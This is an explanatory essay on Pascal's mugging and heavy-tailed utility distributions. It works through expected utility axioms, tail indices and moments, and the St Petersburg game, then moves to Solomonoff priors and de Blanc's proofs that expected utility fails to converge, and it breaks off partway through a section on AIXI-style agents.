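# Pascal's mugging and heavy-tailed utility distributions

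## The thought experiment and the concepts it uses

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward for paying, or threatens enormous harm for refusing. The victim thinks the story is almost certainly false. But if the stakes are large enough, an agent who multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results will still conclude that paying is better. Many people think paying would be absurd, but it is hard to say which step of the calculation is wrong.

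### The two muggings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for Knuth's up-arrows, a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. That number has more digits than the known universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), and 3^^^^3, with its fourth arrow, is far larger.

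Ordinary disbelief cannot offset a number as large as 3^^^^3. Even if the probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, as Yudkowsky puts it, pretty much 3^^^^3. He did not conclude that one should pay, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality. He worried about a machine that would follow the calculation to the letter, without the human instinct to laugh off the threat. His argument depends on the fact that a few symbols can name an enormous number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its complexity.

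Two years later, Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the threat into an offer and used numbers that a reader can check. In the dialogue, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet the next day if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and also refuses an offer of ten times the contents. When asked for the odds that the mugger will keep his word, Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, that 1 in 1,000 was his estimate for getting 100 livres back, and that the chance of this man returning with 20,000 is much lower. As long as the odds fall in this way when the promise grows, the expected return need never exceed what is in the wallet.

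So the mugger changes the currency. He claims magical powers to supply any finite amount of money, or of utility, and asks how probable it is that he has these powers and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) for the powers and one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) for the powers and the honesty together. Only then does the mugger name a figure. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two agree to count as 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

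(1/10¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils

This is the surplus of nearly 100 utils that the mugger cites. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal names a single probability to cover every promise before the mugger says how many days he is offering. This rules out the reply he used earlier, that a larger promise is less likely to be kept. He could otherwise have said that 10¹⁸ days are less likely than 10¹⁶, just as 20,000 livres were less likely than 100. That reply would help him only if the probability fell by a large enough factor, and much of the later dispute is about whether he is justified in thinking it does.

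The argument also doesn't need a mugger. Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that a silent stranger in a stadium has some tiny probability of being a secret benefactor with magic powers, so Pascal should apparently offer the stranger his wallet unasked, then go on to the next stranger. There is also some probability that a stranger would respond to the gift by inflicting many days of misery. Once Pascal counts all these possibilities, it is hard to tell what the expected utility of giving away the wallet would be.

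### Why it is not Pascal's wager

The name alludes to the argument that the historical Blaise Pascal made in the *Pensées*. In the argument's modern form, salvation has infinite utility and every other outcome has finite utility. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a person who gives God's existence any chance should wager for God.

Infinite utility makes Pascal's wager strong but also exposes it to its best objections. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright, and so does a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the wager. Hájek and Jackson conclude that the argument as it stands is invalid, since wagering is not the only way to get the maximum expected utility. This objection doesn't work against the mugger, whose offer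 is finite. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over his wallet, his expected surplus is 49.5 utils instead of 99, so he does better to hand it over outright.

Another old reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward only atheists. If the utilities are all infinite, they are all the same size, and a critic can argue that they cancel. With finite stakes, as Yudkowsky notes, they cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise the tiny difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, determines which choice has the higher expected utility. A weaker form of the objection survives. Hájek and Jackson cite a proposal by Hiller and Hansen that for each mugger there is a symmetric one who would give Pascal the same reward for keeping his wallet. But this is a claim about how the probabilities balance, and the arithmetic of infinity can't be used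 to support it. When Bostrom's Pascal raises doubts about infinite values, the mugger can truthfully reply that his powers are "strictly finite".

Pascal's wager does not need an infinite reward. Any real audience is finite, so someone in it assigns God's existence the lowest positive probability, and a large enough finite reward makes the wager worthwhile even for that person. A prize dominates the decision when it is large enough relative to its probability, and an infinite prize is only the extreme case.

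### Expected utility and its axioms

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its results in each possible state of the world, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Hájek and Jackson use the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0.

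The classic argument for choosing by this sum is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from preferences between lotteries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four axioms.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. Some philosophers doubt this for cases such as teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty.
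- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone whose preferences run in a circle will trade A for B, B for C, and then pay to get A back.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain, as the axiom would lead one to expect.
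- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B is at least as good as the same chance p of A, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.

Pascal's wager violates the continuity axiom. Any positive chance of salvation, an infinite good, is worth more than a dollar, and a zero chance is worth less, so no chance of salvation is worth exactly a dollar. The mugger's offer does not violate continuity in this way.

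Independence is the axiom that matters most for the mugging and the one people most often violate. The standard example is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices about a draw from 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in either option, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now prefer the chance of $2,500. Only a part common to both options has changed, so under independence their preference should stay the same.

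Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expectation of some utility function. The independence axiom makes the weight of an outcome proportional to its probability. An agent who accepts the axioms must therefore give a chance of one in 10 quadrillion exactly that weight, rather than ignore it because it is small. To keep the wallet, such an agent has to dispute the probability or the utility.

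### Value, utility and ceilings

In this theorem, a person's utilities are derived from their choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. If they are indifferent between a ticket to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

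The spacing of utilities matters as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4.

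Value is distinct from utility: it measures how good an outcome is, and utility may be a curved function of it. Daniel Bernoulli made this point about money in 1738. A rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper would be foolish to do so, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to him than the rest. Bostrom's Pascal applies no such curve to happy days, because he thinks 2,000 of them are twice as good as 1,000 and does not believe in risk aversion.

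Diminishing returns alone would not protect Pascal. Suppose that his utility is the square root of the number of happy days he has ahead, and that he has 10,000 of them. Giving up his wallet, which is worth one happy day, lowers his utility by about 0.005. A 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days adds only about 0.0000001 to his expected utility, so he refuses. If the mugger raises the offer to 10²⁸ days, the same chance adds about 0.01, and Pascal pays. This utility function is unbounded, meaning that it grows without limit, however slowly. A bounded function has a ceiling. For example, if n happy days had utility n/(n + 10,000), no number of days could give Pascal a utility of 1. He would start at one half, and giving up the wallet would lower his utility by about 0.000025. A 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of endless happy days would add less than a billionth of that amount.

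Utilities can be unbounded without any of them being infinite, just as every whole number is finite though there is no largest one. The encyclopedia's survey, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), distinguishes two sources of trouble. Pascal's wager has an outcome of infinite utility, whereas other paradoxes need only finite utilities with no upper limit and an infinite number of possible states. Pascal's mugging also involves only finite utilities.

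### Priors and the shape of a gamble

A prior is the probability an agent assigns before seeing the evidence in question. Suppose Pascal thinks that one stranger in a million has magic powers, that every such stranger would say so, and that one ordinary stranger in a thousand would falsely claim the same. After hearing a stranger make the claim, he should put the chance that the stranger has magic powers at about 1 in 1,000. His estimate of one in 10 quadrillion also comes after the mugger has spoken, and it must rest on a much more general prior about what strangers can do.

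The remaining terms describe the shape of a distribution, which is how an agent's probability is spread over the possible results. The mean is the average result, with each result weighted by its probability. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical spread in the original units. Skewness measures lopsidedness and equals the average cubed difference from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A long shot at a large prize, such as a free raffle ticket, has a high positive skewness. These quantities are built from moments, which are the averages of the first, second, third and higher powers of the result.

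| | Raffle ticket | The mugger's offer, less the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $100 | 10¹⁸ utils |
| Chance of winning | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Mean | 1 | 99 |
| Variance | 99 | about 10²⁰ |
| Standard deviation | about 10 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Skewness | about 9.8 | about 10⁸ |

The tail is the far end of a distribution, and its heaviness depends on how fast the probability of exceeding a level x falls as x rises. The raffle ticket's tail stops at $100. In a power-law tail, the probability falls roughly like x to the power −a, where a is the tail index. Doubling x cuts the probability to a quarter when the index is 2 but only to a half when it is 1, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. Here, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls no faster than roughly a power law, so some of its moments are infinite or undefined.

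Every value in the right-hand column of the table is finite and defined. The mugger's offer, like the raffle ticket, has only two possible results, so it has a largest payoff. It therefore seems natural to treat the mugging and the paradoxes of infinite expectation as separate problems, and Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) lists them separately among the troubles for expected value. One item is gambles such as the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing lottery with finite prizes and an infinite mean. Another is the mugging, where a minuscule chance of a vast but finite payoff outweighs a modest certain one.

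The mugger could have named any number. He raised his offer a hundredfold, and nothing in Pascal's stated odds would have stopped him from doing it again. The bet Pascal accepts covers one outcome in a probability distribution over all the amounts of good that might follow if he hands over his wallet. If those amounts grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the distribution can have infinite variance or no finite mean, even though each bet taken alone has a finite mean and variance. The puzzle is whether Pascal loses his wallet because of the single bet or because of the whole distribution.

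## Which moments fail, and what each failure does

### When a larger promise always wins

Pascal lost his wallet because his odds stayed at one in 10 quadrillion however much the mugger promised. Suppose instead that his odds depend on the promise, and let p(n) be his credence, after hearing a promise of n utils, that the mugger will keep it. The promise is then worth n × p(n) utils to him. If this product has no upper limit, the mugger can get a wallet of any value by naming a large enough n. If the product never exceeds some number B, Pascal will never give up more than B utils for a promise.

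A commenter on the forum LessWrong stated this condition in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*. The commenter compared promises that differ only in the number named, and noted that if the product has a limit, the mugger can exceed it only by producing further evidence.

The outcome depends on how fast Pascal's credence p(n) in a promise of n utils falls as n grows, and Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three cases. If credence shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, Pascal gives up his wallet once the promise is large enough. For example, if p(n) is 1/(1,000√n), a promise of a million utils is worth 1 util in expectation and a promise of a trillion is worth 1,000. If credence shrinks exactly as fast as the promise grows, larger promises are worth no more than smaller ones. When p(n) is 1/(2n), every promise is worth half a util, and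 Pascal never gives up a wallet worth 1. (With 5/n, he would give up that wallet for any promise above 5 utils but keep a wallet worth 6.) If credence shrinks faster than the promise grows, larger promises are worth less. When p(n) is 1/n², for example, a promise of n utils is worth only 1/n.

Pascal assigns the same probability to every promise, which is hard to defend. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that the mugger would have about a 0.8 chance of delivering if he promised an easy card trick, so Pascal should lower his credence sharply when the promise is quadrillions of years of life. That seems right, but it does not show that credence falls fast enough to offset the larger rewards. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that under a broad class of priors favouring simple hypotheses, expected utility does not converge if utility is unbounded.

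Branwen makes a stronger objection, that Pascal cannot hold the same minimum credence for every promise because infinitely many such credences would add up to infinity. This would work if the mugger could keep at most one of the promises, but a being with unlimited powers could keep them all. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is his probability of having met such a being, so his credences are consistent. But they place a fixed probability beyond every finite amount, so their tail is heavier than any power law's.

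### The tail index and the moments

The heavy tail is in how Pascal's credence falls as the promises grow, not in any single bet. Suppose Pascal has a prior over the most this stranger could deliver, the stranger keeps any promise within his power, and hearing the promise tells Pascal nothing new. Then p(n) is the probability that the stranger can deliver at least n utils. If p(n) falls like n^(−a), where a is the tail index, a promise of n utils is worth about n^(1−a). As n increases, this value grows without limit if a is below 1 and shrinks if a is above 1.

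The same arithmetic determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Results between x and 2x have a probability proportional to x^(−a), so they add roughly x^(1−a) to the mean. Results between 2x and 4x add 2^(1−a) times as much. With an index of 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the previous one, so the total is finite. With an index of 1, each doubling adds the same amount, and below 1 each adds more than the last, so in both cases the total has no limit. The variance depends on squared results, so the factor becomes 2^(2−a), and the variance is finite only if the index is above 2.

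Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the general rule for the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, in which every result is at least 1 and the probability of exceeding x is exactly x^(−a). Its moment of order k is infinite if and only if the index a is k or less. The mean and variance are therefore both finite when a is above 2, though skewness is finite only when a is above 3. When a is above 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too.

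An index of 1 can arise from a simple set-up. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1/U exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x, so 1/U has an infinite mean.

As the index a falls towards 1, a growing share of the mean comes from very rare results. Newman derives this share in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The top fraction q of a Pareto distribution starts at the level x where x^(−a) = q. Results above x supply a fraction x^(1−a) of the mean, so the top fraction q supplies q^(1−1/a) of it.

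| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Share of the mean from the top millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | about 28% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | all of it |

When the index is 1.1, the mean is finite but hard to learn from experience. A sample of 100,000 draws has a 90 per cent chance of containing none from the top millionth, and the expected average of such a sample is about 7.9, although the true mean is 11. Most people who estimate the mean from 100,000 draws will get too low a figure and will see no sign of the error in their data.

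If gains and losses both have tails of index 1 or less, the gains add up to plus infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the mean is undefined. Chen and Wang's example is the Cauchy distribution, a curve with one peak, symmetric about 0, and an index of 1 on each side. Its mean is undefined despite the symmetry because the answer depends on how the results are counted. Counting only the results between −T and T gives 0 as T grows. Counting from −T to 2T gives an answer that approaches 0.22, and counting from −T to T² gives one that grows without limit. The definition of an expectation does not favour any of these ways of counting. The Pasadena game, a coin-tossing lottery with alternating gains and losses, raises the same difficulty.

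Chen and Wang also report a stranger consequence of having no mean, which Puccetti and colleagues proved in 2019. Three gambles that each have the standard Cauchy distribution can be linked so that their results always add up to 0.66, a sure gain, or so that they always add up to −0.66, a sure loss. If the gambles had a finite mean, the only possible guaranteed total would be three times that mean.

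An infinite mean is less of a problem than an undefined one, at least formally, because it still ranks a gamble above every sure amount, whereas an undefined mean gives no ranking.

### What happens to averages

One practical argument for maximising expected value is that it works well in the long run. If a gamble has a finite mean, the average result of many independent repetitions converges to that mean, by the law of large numbers. If the variance is also finite, the central limit theorem implies that the typical error in the average after n repetitions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that the errors approximately follow a normal distribution when n is large.

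If the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, the long-run argument survives in a weaker form. Nassim Taleb shows in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that the law of large numbers still holds for stable distributions with an index above 1. A distribution is stable if the sum of several independent copies has the same shape as a single copy, apart from its position and scale. The normal and Cauchy distributions are both stable. *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) states and briefly proves the generalised central limit theorem, which implies that sums of power-law gambles with an index below 2 approach a stable distribution with the same index, so adding the gambles up does not thin out the tail.

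The average converges, but slowly. With a tail index of a, its error after n repetitions shrinks like n^(1/a − 1). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many repetitions when the variance is finite, 1,000 times as many when the index is 1.5, and 100 billion times as many when it is 1.1.

Infinite variance doesn't always rule out a normal limit. A Pareto distribution with an index of exactly 2 has infinite variance, but its sums still approach the normal distribution if one divides them by √(n log n) instead of √n. Börgers and Greengard (2017), in *Slow Convergence in Generalized Central Limit Theorems*, prove that convergence of this kind is at best logarithmic. The normal approximation is therefore accurate only for exponentially large n, so it may be of little use to someone who can take only a limited number of gambles.

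The law of large numbers fails at an index of 1 or below. Newman explains that every sample still has a finite average, because it contains finitely many finite numbers, but if the experiment is repeated, the averages differ enormously and are occasionally huge. Chen and Wang note that for gambles with only positive results, the running average tends to infinity.

Averaging can fail even for symmetric gambles, where large losses are as likely as large gains. *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails* (2016) attributes this failure to outliers when the index is below 1. The largest result in a sample is comparable in size to all the others put together, and there is usually no result of similar size and opposite sign to cancel it. For the Cauchy distribution, the average of a million gambles has the same distribution as a single gamble. Averaging makes things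 worse when the index is 1/2. For the Lévy distribution, a stable distribution with that index and only positive results, the average of 100 gambles has the distribution of a single gamble multiplied by 100.

Diversification also makes extreme results more likely when the tail index is below 1. Suppose someone can put everything into one gamble or split it equally between two independent ones with the same tail index a. For a large x, half of one gamble exceeds x with probability (2x)^(−a), and there are two chances of this, so the split exceeds x about 2^(1−a) times as often as the single gamble does. The split therefore halves the chance of an extreme result when a is 2, but raises it by about 41 per cent when a is 1/2. Chen and Wang cite a proof that for independent Pareto gambles with an index of 1 or less, the split is at least as likely as the single gamble to exceed any given level.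 Anyone who prefers more to less should therefore split their stake if the results are gains and avoid splitting it if they are losses, whatever their attitude to risk.

The law of large numbers and the central limit theorem apply to Pascal's original bet, but they help him little, because he would need about 10 quadrillion repetitions before a win became likely. For a similar case, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion calculated that someone who owned all the money in the world and spent it on one-in-a-quadrillion chances at $10 each would have a 94 per cent probability of running out before winning once.

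The law of large numbers also assumes independent trials. Another commenter there observes that most of the doubt about such an offer may be about whether anyone can win at all. Repeated attempts will almost certainly produce a win if the game is real, but no number of them will help if it is not. Repetition therefore cannot average out this doubt, regardless of the tail's shape.

### The St Petersburg game

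The best-known gamble with an infinite mean sits exactly at an index of 1. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player 2ⁿ ducats if this happens on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 ducat to the expectation:

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The probability of winning more than x ducats lies between 1/x and 2/x. A player who cares only about expected ducats should pay any price to play, but few people would pay more than 20.

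Gut and Martin-Löf (2015) vary the multiplier in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*. A small change in it can make the mean or the variance infinite. If the prize is rⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the mean is finite whenever r is below 2, and it equals r/(2 − r). The mean is 3 ducats when r is 1.5, 19 when r is 1.9, and 199 when r is 1.99. The variance is finite only when r is below √2, or about 1.41. A player who could not tell from a few rounds whether the multiplier was 1.9 or 2 would not know whether the fair price was 19 ducats or infinite.

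With the multiplier at 2, the average win doesn't settle at a fixed value over many games, but it grows fairly regularly. William Feller proved that the total from n games, divided by n log₂ n, approaches 1 in probability. The longest run of tosses in n games is typically about log₂ n, and each length up to that point adds about 1 ducat to the average. The average win is therefore roughly 10 ducats over a thousand games, 20 over a million and 30 over a billion. Feller's result suggests a fair fee for someone who commits to a given number of games, but it doesn't help with the original puzzle, which is about playing once.

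Even these averages are unreliable. Gut and Martin-Löf show that as the number of games n doubles from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and so on, the spread of the gap between the average win and log₂ n never narrows, because of the occasional enormous win. *Strong laws of large numbers for intermediately trimmed sums* (2016) states that, in general, no scaling makes the running total settle with certainty when the mean is infinite. *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit* (2015) notes that discarding the largest win does give the remaining St Petersburg total well-behaved limits. With an index below 1, discarding any fixed number of wins would not be enough.

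The game also shows that an infinite mean does not guarantee that a mugging with a single prize will succeed. Suppose a mugger sells the prizes separately, so that each ticket pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise nothing. Every ticket has an expected value of exactly 1, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger prize. To extract more, he must bundle the tickets. The first 50 together are worth 50, and the complete set is worth more than any sum the customer has. The condition on n × p(n) determines whether Pascal is safe from a mugger who promises a single amount. To be safe from one who offers whole lotteries, he also needs the sum of these terms to be finite.

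If utility is a logarithmic function of money, as Bernoulli proposed, the St Petersburg game has a finite expected utility. Chen and Wang point out that it is easy to design another lottery that restores the problem, such as one with a prize whose logarithm is 2ⁿ.

### Before and after the offer

In the simple model that began the discussion of moments, Pascal is safe if his prior gives a finite expectation to what a stranger might do for him. Results of n or more contribute at least n × p(n) to the mean, so no promise can be worth more than the mean. But that model assumed that Pascal learns nothing from hearing the promise.

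*Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, another LessWrong post, starts from a prior expectation that converges unconditionally, meaning that it stays finite even when losses are counted as gains. Pascal's expectation will then still be finite after any evidence to which he gave a positive probability. The post's author concludes that with a suitable prior one need never worry that evidence will break expected utility. This is correct in the sense that the expectation stays finite. But the proof bounds the new expectation only by the prior total, with losses counted as gains, divided by the probability of the evidence, so the bound gets weaker as the evidence gets rarer.

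An example shows how much room this leaves. Number the possible promises 1, 2, 3 and so on. Promise i is for i × 10^i utils, and Pascal's credence on hearing it is 1 in 10^i, so paying is worth i utils to him. He expects to hear promise i with probability 1/2^i. Before the stranger speaks, the expected value of all the promises together is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2 utils

If the wallet is worth 10 utils, always paying is a bad rule, because it gives up 10 utils to gain 2. But if the stranger makes promise 20, paying is worth 20 utils, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The stranger could get a wallet of any value by making a high enough promise.

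Committing himself in advance would not help Pascal. By his own prior, the best policy is to refuse promises 1 to 10 and accept every promise from 11 upwards. He expects to hear one of these later promises about once in a thousand encounters, and the policy gains him about 0.002 utils per encounter. His expectations before and after the offer are consistent, and the earlier figure is low only because he believes people seldom make such promises.

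That belief is a weak defence, because a large promise is as easy to make as a small one. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* acknowledges that convergence could come from large threats being very unlikely either to be carried out or to be made. Someone who has just heard a large threat is protected only if it is very unlikely to be carried out.

A better-informed Pascal would allow for liars. Suppose honest promises are exactly as common as before, but dishonest strangers make so many large promises that the probability of hearing promise i is proportional to 1/i². Then no promise is worth more than about 6.6 utils, and promise 20 is worth about 0.013, because the more freely people make extravagant promises, the weaker the evidence each one provides. But this works only if the ratio of liars to honest benefactors grows quickly enough with the size of the promise, which is again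 an assumption about how fast credence falls.

The same difficulty came up in the LessWrong discussion. One participant proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which says that in any given state of knowledge, the probability of an event multiplied by its utility must have an upper limit across all events. The commenter who had stated the n × p(n) condition replied that a mugger can change the state of knowledge by speaking, so the limit may rise without end from one promise to the next, even if each state has one. A single limit for all states of knowledge would prevent this, but the axiom's proposer objected that, if utility is unbounded, no evidence could then make some very large goods credible, even if they were real. The commenter's own rule is narrower and limits only what the mugger can gain by changing the number in an otherwise identical statement. Under that rule, a promise alone has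 limited force, but Pascal could still respond to evidence such as the sky rearranging itself on command.

### Why infinite variance is the wrong test

Infinite variance is not enough for a mugging. If the stranger's power in the simple model has a tail index of 1.5, its variance is infinite, but a promise of n utils is worth only 1/√n. Pascal should therefore keep a wallet worth 1 util whatever the stranger promises, and his reason to refuse gets stronger as the promise grows.

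A mugging does not need infinite variance either. In the example of the numbered promises, the amount that Pascal might receive has infinite variance before the stranger speaks. If the promises are rarer, so that he expects to hear promise i with probability 1 in 100^i and usually hears no promise at all, the variance falls to about 0.15. A rule that penalised variance in the prior would then impose almost no penalty. But the credence he gives each promise once he hears it is the same as before, so promise 20 is still worth 20 utils and he still hands over his wallet.

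## How a prior based on simplicity produces the tail

Pascal's credences have so far been stipulated, but they should come from a theory of priors. Ray Solomonoff published the best-known formal theory in 1964. It starts from an idea most people accept, that simple hypotheses are more likely than complicated ones, and it leads to a tail heavier than any power law.

### Solomonoff's prior

In this theory, a hypothesis is a computer program that generates the agent's observations. A universal computer can run any program. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the program it reads, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). This probability is the program's weight, so each additional bit halves it. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

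The prior probability of a string of observations is the total weight of the programs that print it. The length of the shortest such program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Tadaki (2008) explains in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the string's probability equals 2^(−K) up to a constant factor. Choosing a different universal computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, so it cannot change how fast the tail falls.

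Yudkowsky had this prior in mind when he observed that a threat can grow much faster than its complexity. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world where the mugger's story is true, apart from the number of arrows in his threat. With a simple code for that number, doubling it takes 2 more bits. Going from four arrows to eight then divides the weight by only 4, while the number of victims rises from 3^^^^3 to 3^^^^^^^^3. Yudkowsky notes that magic powers are much more complex than the words for them suggest, so 1,000 bits may be far too few. But the extra bits would reduce the weight of every threat by the same factor, and a few more arrows will increase the number of victims by a larger one.

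The mugger has to choose his number carefully. Most large numbers have no short description, and a typical number n with 60 binary digits takes about 60 bits or more to specify. Its weight is about 1/n or less, so a promise of exactly n utils is worth little. A number such as 3^^^^3 gets far more weight than most numbers of similar size because a short program can print it.

These exceptional numbers make the whole tail heavy. In *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, Bauwens (2013) compares the prior's weights on the whole numbers with any convergent series that a computer can generate. The prior's tail is at least as heavy as the series' tail, up to a constant factor. The series could follow a power law with a positive index as close to 0 as we like, so the prior's tail index is 0.

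*Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) measures the same tail by how far out one must go before less than 2^(−m) of the weight remains. This distance is a version of the busy beaver function, which gives the largest result that programs of a limited size can produce before they stop. The function eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. Unlike Pascal's fixed credence, the tail of Solomonoff's prior falls towards zero, but more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero.

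### De Blanc's proof

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows how this affects expected utility. In his proof, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses the input and cares about the output. It has already tried a finite number of inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results.

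The proof needs two conditions. First, a program must be able to take any hypothesis and calculate a positive number no greater than its probability, though the probability itself need not be computable. Solomonoff's weights meet this condition because anyone can count the bits in a program, and a much harsher penalty on length, such as 2^(−2^L), would meet it too. Second, the absolute value of the utility must always be at least as great as some unbounded computable function.

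Suppose all programs are numbered, and let k be an input that the agent has not tried. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on k, leaving out programs that never finish. No program can calculate B(j) for every j, because no general method can tell which programs will finish.

De Blanc first proves that B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. Suppose B exceeded f only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is always greater than B. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows that a program can use its own number, so there is a program whose number is s and which returns F(s) on every input. This program is one of the first s programs, so B(s) must be at least F(s), which contradicts F always being greater than B.

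Each program can be turned into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis built from program n returns the known results on inputs the agent has tried. On any other input, it runs program n on k and searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the resulting number. The search always succeeds because the computable function under the utility has no upper limit. If program n finishes on k, the hypothesis is a computable function that fits all the evidence, so the agent must give it a positive probability. Applying this construction to whichever of the first j programs produces B(j) gives a hypothesis, H(j), whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value.

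It remains to show that the probabilities do not shrink fast enough to compensate. A computer can carry out the construction and then calculate the floor under each new hypothesis's probability. Take the lowest floor among the hypotheses built from the first j programs, and let q(j) be 1 divided by it, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many values of j. For each of them,

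|utility of H(j)| × probability of H(j) ≥ B(j) × 1/q(j) ≥ 1

The expected utility of input k is a sum that includes all these terms. The terms come from infinitely many hypotheses, because B(j) grows without limit and each hypothesis assigns k only one utility. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge.

A stronger preference for simplicity does not make the expected utility converge. A harsher computable penalty on length makes q grow faster, but B still exceeds the new q infinitely often. More evidence does not make it converge either, because the proof works for any finite set of known results. Since k could be any option the agent has not tried, the expected utility of keeping the wallet also fails to converge.

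### From single choices to policies

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the argument to agents like AIXI. The agent acts, the environment returns a perception that may depend on all the actions so far, and the cycle repeats forever. Utility is a function of the endless sequence of perceptions.

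The 2009 proof requires utility to be "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can sometimes compute a lower bound on utility from the first part of a sequence of perceptions, and that these lower bounds can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each perception is a happy or an unhappy day, and utility is the number of happy days before the first unhappy one. After 1,000 happy days and then an unhappy one, a program can output a utility of 1,000, and the same is true for any other number of happy days.

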